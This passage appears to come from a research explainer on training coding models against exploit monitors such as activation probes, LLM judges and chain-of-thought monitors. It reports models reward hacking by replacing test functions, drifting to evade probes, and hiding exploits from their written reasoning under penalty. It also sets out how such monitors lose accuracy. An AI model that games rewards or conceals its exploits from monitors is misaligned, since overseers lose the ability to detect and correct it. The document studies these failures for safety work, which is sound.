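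A judge's initial accuracy poorly predicted how well it would work during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B were 85% and 86% accurate before training, but the trained model solved 19.4% of coding problems with GLM 5.1 as the judge and 12.7% with Qwen3-235B.

### How much of the reward comes from the monitor

Wong and colleagues suspected that a model learns evasion when the monitor supplies too much of its reward. They define "monitor reward dominance" as

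$$\operatorname{avg}\left(\frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}\right),$$

averaged over the first 20 training steps. Here $r_{\text{monitor}}$ is the penalty, $r_{\text{format}}$ is the reward for code that compiles, and $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the reward for passing the tests. Suppose every answer compiles, 20% pass, and the monitor flags 10% at a cost of 3 points each. The average penalty is 0.3, the average of the other rewards is $0.5 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.1$, and the dominance is about 0.27.

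Exploits are still rare in the first 20 steps, so nearly all of these penalties fall on honest answers. The measure therefore depends mostly on how often the monitor wrongly flags honest answers and how much reward each mistake removes.

The experiments varied the size of the penalty, the monitor's threshold, and the form of the response, which was either a graded penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty for scores above the threshold, or discarding the episode. Higher dominance was correlated with fewer runs that ended in exploits or collapsed (r = −0.65). For probes, it was also correlated with more negative drift, which means more evasion (r = −0.24). When light penalties failed, the cause was not that the model had first learned to evade the monitor.

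The evidence that strong signals suppress exploits is better than the evidence that they teach evasion. The correlation of −0.65 for suppression accounts for 42% of the variation, compared with about 6% for the correlation of −0.24 for drift. However, the suppression correlation compares monitor setups, while the drift correlation appears to compare single runs, which vary more. There is no comparable result for judges, whose dominance never rose above 0.15.

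Discarding answers flagged by probes eliminated the drift, probably because a discarded answer contributes no reward signal that could teach the model to look different to the probe. Some of these runs still ended in exploits, but of kinds the probe had missed from the start. Discarding answers flagged by judges brought no benefit.

### Runs that collapsed under heavy penalties

When the graded penalty could reach 6 points, twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of runs collapsed. In those runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and returned answers that barely triggered the probe.

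A probe penalty can make not attempting a problem the best option when the model can't solve it. For example, an honest failure that compiles and gets a probe score of 0.3 earns $0.5 - 6 \times 0.3 = -1.3$, while an answer that compiles but makes no attempt, with a score of 0.03, earns 0.32. A correct solution with a score of 0.3 would still earn 1.7. If one answer out of 16 makes no attempt and the others all fail honestly with the same score, the answer that makes no attempt gets an advantage of +3.87.

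Only 12 of the study's 670 training runs collapsed, and two of those had a different cause. In the runs that collapsed while training against a probe, drift averaged −0.62, far more than in ordinary exploiting runs. These collapses left the trainer with a low exploit rate and a useless model. Wong and colleagues count them as evasion, though they aren't concealment in the usual sense because the model had no exploit to hide.

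### Drift without exploits

A probe can also lose its accuracy while the model behaves well. In one run, Wong and colleagues set the threshold so low that the probe flagged about 60% of answers at first. No exploits appeared, so every flag was false. By step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing, with a drift of −0.2. The probe had caught 89% of exploits recorded in other runs before this training, but caught only 48% of them afterwards.

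Honest answers received more reward when the probe scored the model's activations as less suspicious, so training lowered the probe's scores in general. This change was not visible in the model's answers. If the model had discovered the exploit later in training, the probe would have missed about half the cases.

A probe trained on examples of the exact exploit, taken from the first three unmonitored runs, had a similar problem. When those three runs were repeated with the probe as a penalty, exploits never took hold and drift was zero. In seven runs with the training data in a different order, the probe still suppressed exploits well, but drift averaged −0.32. A low exploit rate therefore doesn't show that the monitor still works. A trainer can check this by testing the monitor on the same recorded exploits before and after training.

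### What ten runs changed

In the December 2025 benchmark, which used three runs per setup, discarding with perfect labels kept exploits at 0.9%. In the new study, exploits took over in four of ten runs with the same response. If the true rate of takeover is 40%, there is about a 22% chance that none of three runs would be taken over, so the earlier result may have been partly luck. The new runs were also twice as long, at 400 steps.

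As the team had suspected, the cause seems to be that the filter kept answers that replaced the test function but also solved the problem. It also kept answers that replaced the function and failed. Those earned the same 0.5 as an honest failure, so nothing discouraged the attempt to replace the function.

Penalties also look less reliable than they did in the benchmark. There, exploits rose above 20% in only one penalty run with an imperfect monitor. In the new study, most runs with the ordinary probe or judge penalty ended in exploits. The studies differed in environment as well as number of runs, but three runs were clearly too few to rank the responses.

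Wong and colleagues now recommend discarding flagged episodes rather than applying a penalty when the monitor is a probe, with a threshold low enough to remove failed attempts too. They tested this approach, along with easier training problems, in the other two environments. In the medical environment, the share of exploits fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance dropped by only 1.2 points. In the biography environment, the share fell by 9 points, and discarding did slightly worse than a penalty. The probe had caught 68% of exploits in its original test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

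A penalty from a stronger judge with a lower threshold did better. It cut exploits by 23.2 points in the medical environment and by 86.2 points in the biography environment, where it eliminated nearly all of them. So the advantage of discarding seems specific to some probes, and a penalty can work better if the monitor is good enough.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

A penalty on an agent's written reasoning can teach a different kind of concealment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

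| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Exploit-related wording in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of exploiting in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Exploits that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of exploits |

The model wrote about exploits much less while exploiting somewhat more. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement.

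If the signs of exploiting are proportional to the number of exploits, there were 126 exploits at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned exploits rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Most exploits were therefore still visible in the reasoning, even though wording about exploits fell steeply. The model may have mentioned each exploit fewer times, or written less about exploits it considered and rejected.

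In a comparable run, the developers hid the reasoning from the grader, and exploit-related wording stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such wording. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the 26% rise in signs of exploiting, because ordinary training on an exploitable reward could alone produce that rise.

The effect may also vary by model. Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with less control might be less able to leave its exploits out. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi says that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

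Exploits would be much harder to detect if agents stopped revealing them in their reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, describes using GPT-4o to look for exploits during the training of a reasoning model on agentic coding tasks. The monitor worked much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

### Penalizing the action but not the reasoning

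Penalizing all of step 25 in episode D would also penalize the reasoning the agent wrote before the edit. Suppose the step has 200 tokens, with 180 for reasoning and 20 for the command that edits the tests. If the trainer spreads a penalty of 2 evenly over them, 1.8 of it falls on the reasoning. Narrowing the penalty to one step therefore doesn't avoid the problem in Google's run, because most of the penalty still falls on the text that a monitor needs to read.

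The trainer can apply the penalty only to the command's 20 tokens, so that each gets −0.1 instead of −0.01. If D keeps its final reward, the trainer also needs to mask the reasoning in step 25, or training would reinforce it.

Whether training encourages agents to conceal exploits also depends on what the monitor reads. Suppose a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 90% of exploits that the agent mentions there and 40% of those it doesn't, while a monitor that reads only actions catches 40% of both. If a caught exploit earns −1 and any other earns 1, the average reward under the first monitor is −0.8 for exploits the agent mentions and 0.2 for those it doesn't. Under the second monitor, the average is 0.2 for both.

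| The monitor reads | Exploit mentioned | Exploit not mentioned | Gain from not mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and actions | −0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Actions only | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The action-only monitor gives the agent no reason to leave an exploit out of its reasoning, but it deters openly stated exploits much less. Consistent with this, the wording of the reasoning in the comparison run at Google held steady once the grader could no longer read it. If training used one reward for the whole answer, as is common, the wording held steady even though the reasoning was still rewarded or penalized for the result.

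A trainer might use the reasoning to find the exploit and then penalize only the command. The mask would keep the penalty from directly discouraging the agent from mentioning its plan, but exploits the agent didn't mention would still escape the penalty more often. Suppose the agent mentions 90 of every 100 exploits, and the penalty removes 81 of those and none of the other 10. The unmentioned share rises from 10% to 53%, even though the agent has not changed how it reasons. A rise in this share therefore isn't always a sign that the agent has learned to hide exploits. In Google's run, however, the estimated number of unmentioned exploits also rose about fourfold, which the removal of mentioned exploits can't explain.

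Masking the reasoning doesn't guarantee that it stays informative, because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the actions. Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues (2026) suggesting that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can also obscure the reasoning.

Google's own policy is stricter than a mask. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, and instead uses what they find to repair the training environments. Under that policy, if a monitor flagged D, the developers would lock the test folder and would not penalize any part of the episode.

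Neither study tests a penalty confined to the exploit's action steps in a long agent episode. Wong and colleagues penalized whole answers, and their probe gave each answer one score. Google's run shows what penalizing the reasoning can do, but not what penalizing only a command would do.

A local penalty avoids the direct pressure on reasoning, but it could still teach an agent to evade the monitor at the flagged actions. False flags may be the greater concern in long episodes. A monitor that wrongly flags 5% of steps will flag an honest 40-step attempt twice on average. Each flag affects only one action, but together they could reward the agent for making honest actions look less suspicious. This happened in the run where the probe lost nearly half of its ability to catch exploits even though no exploits took place.
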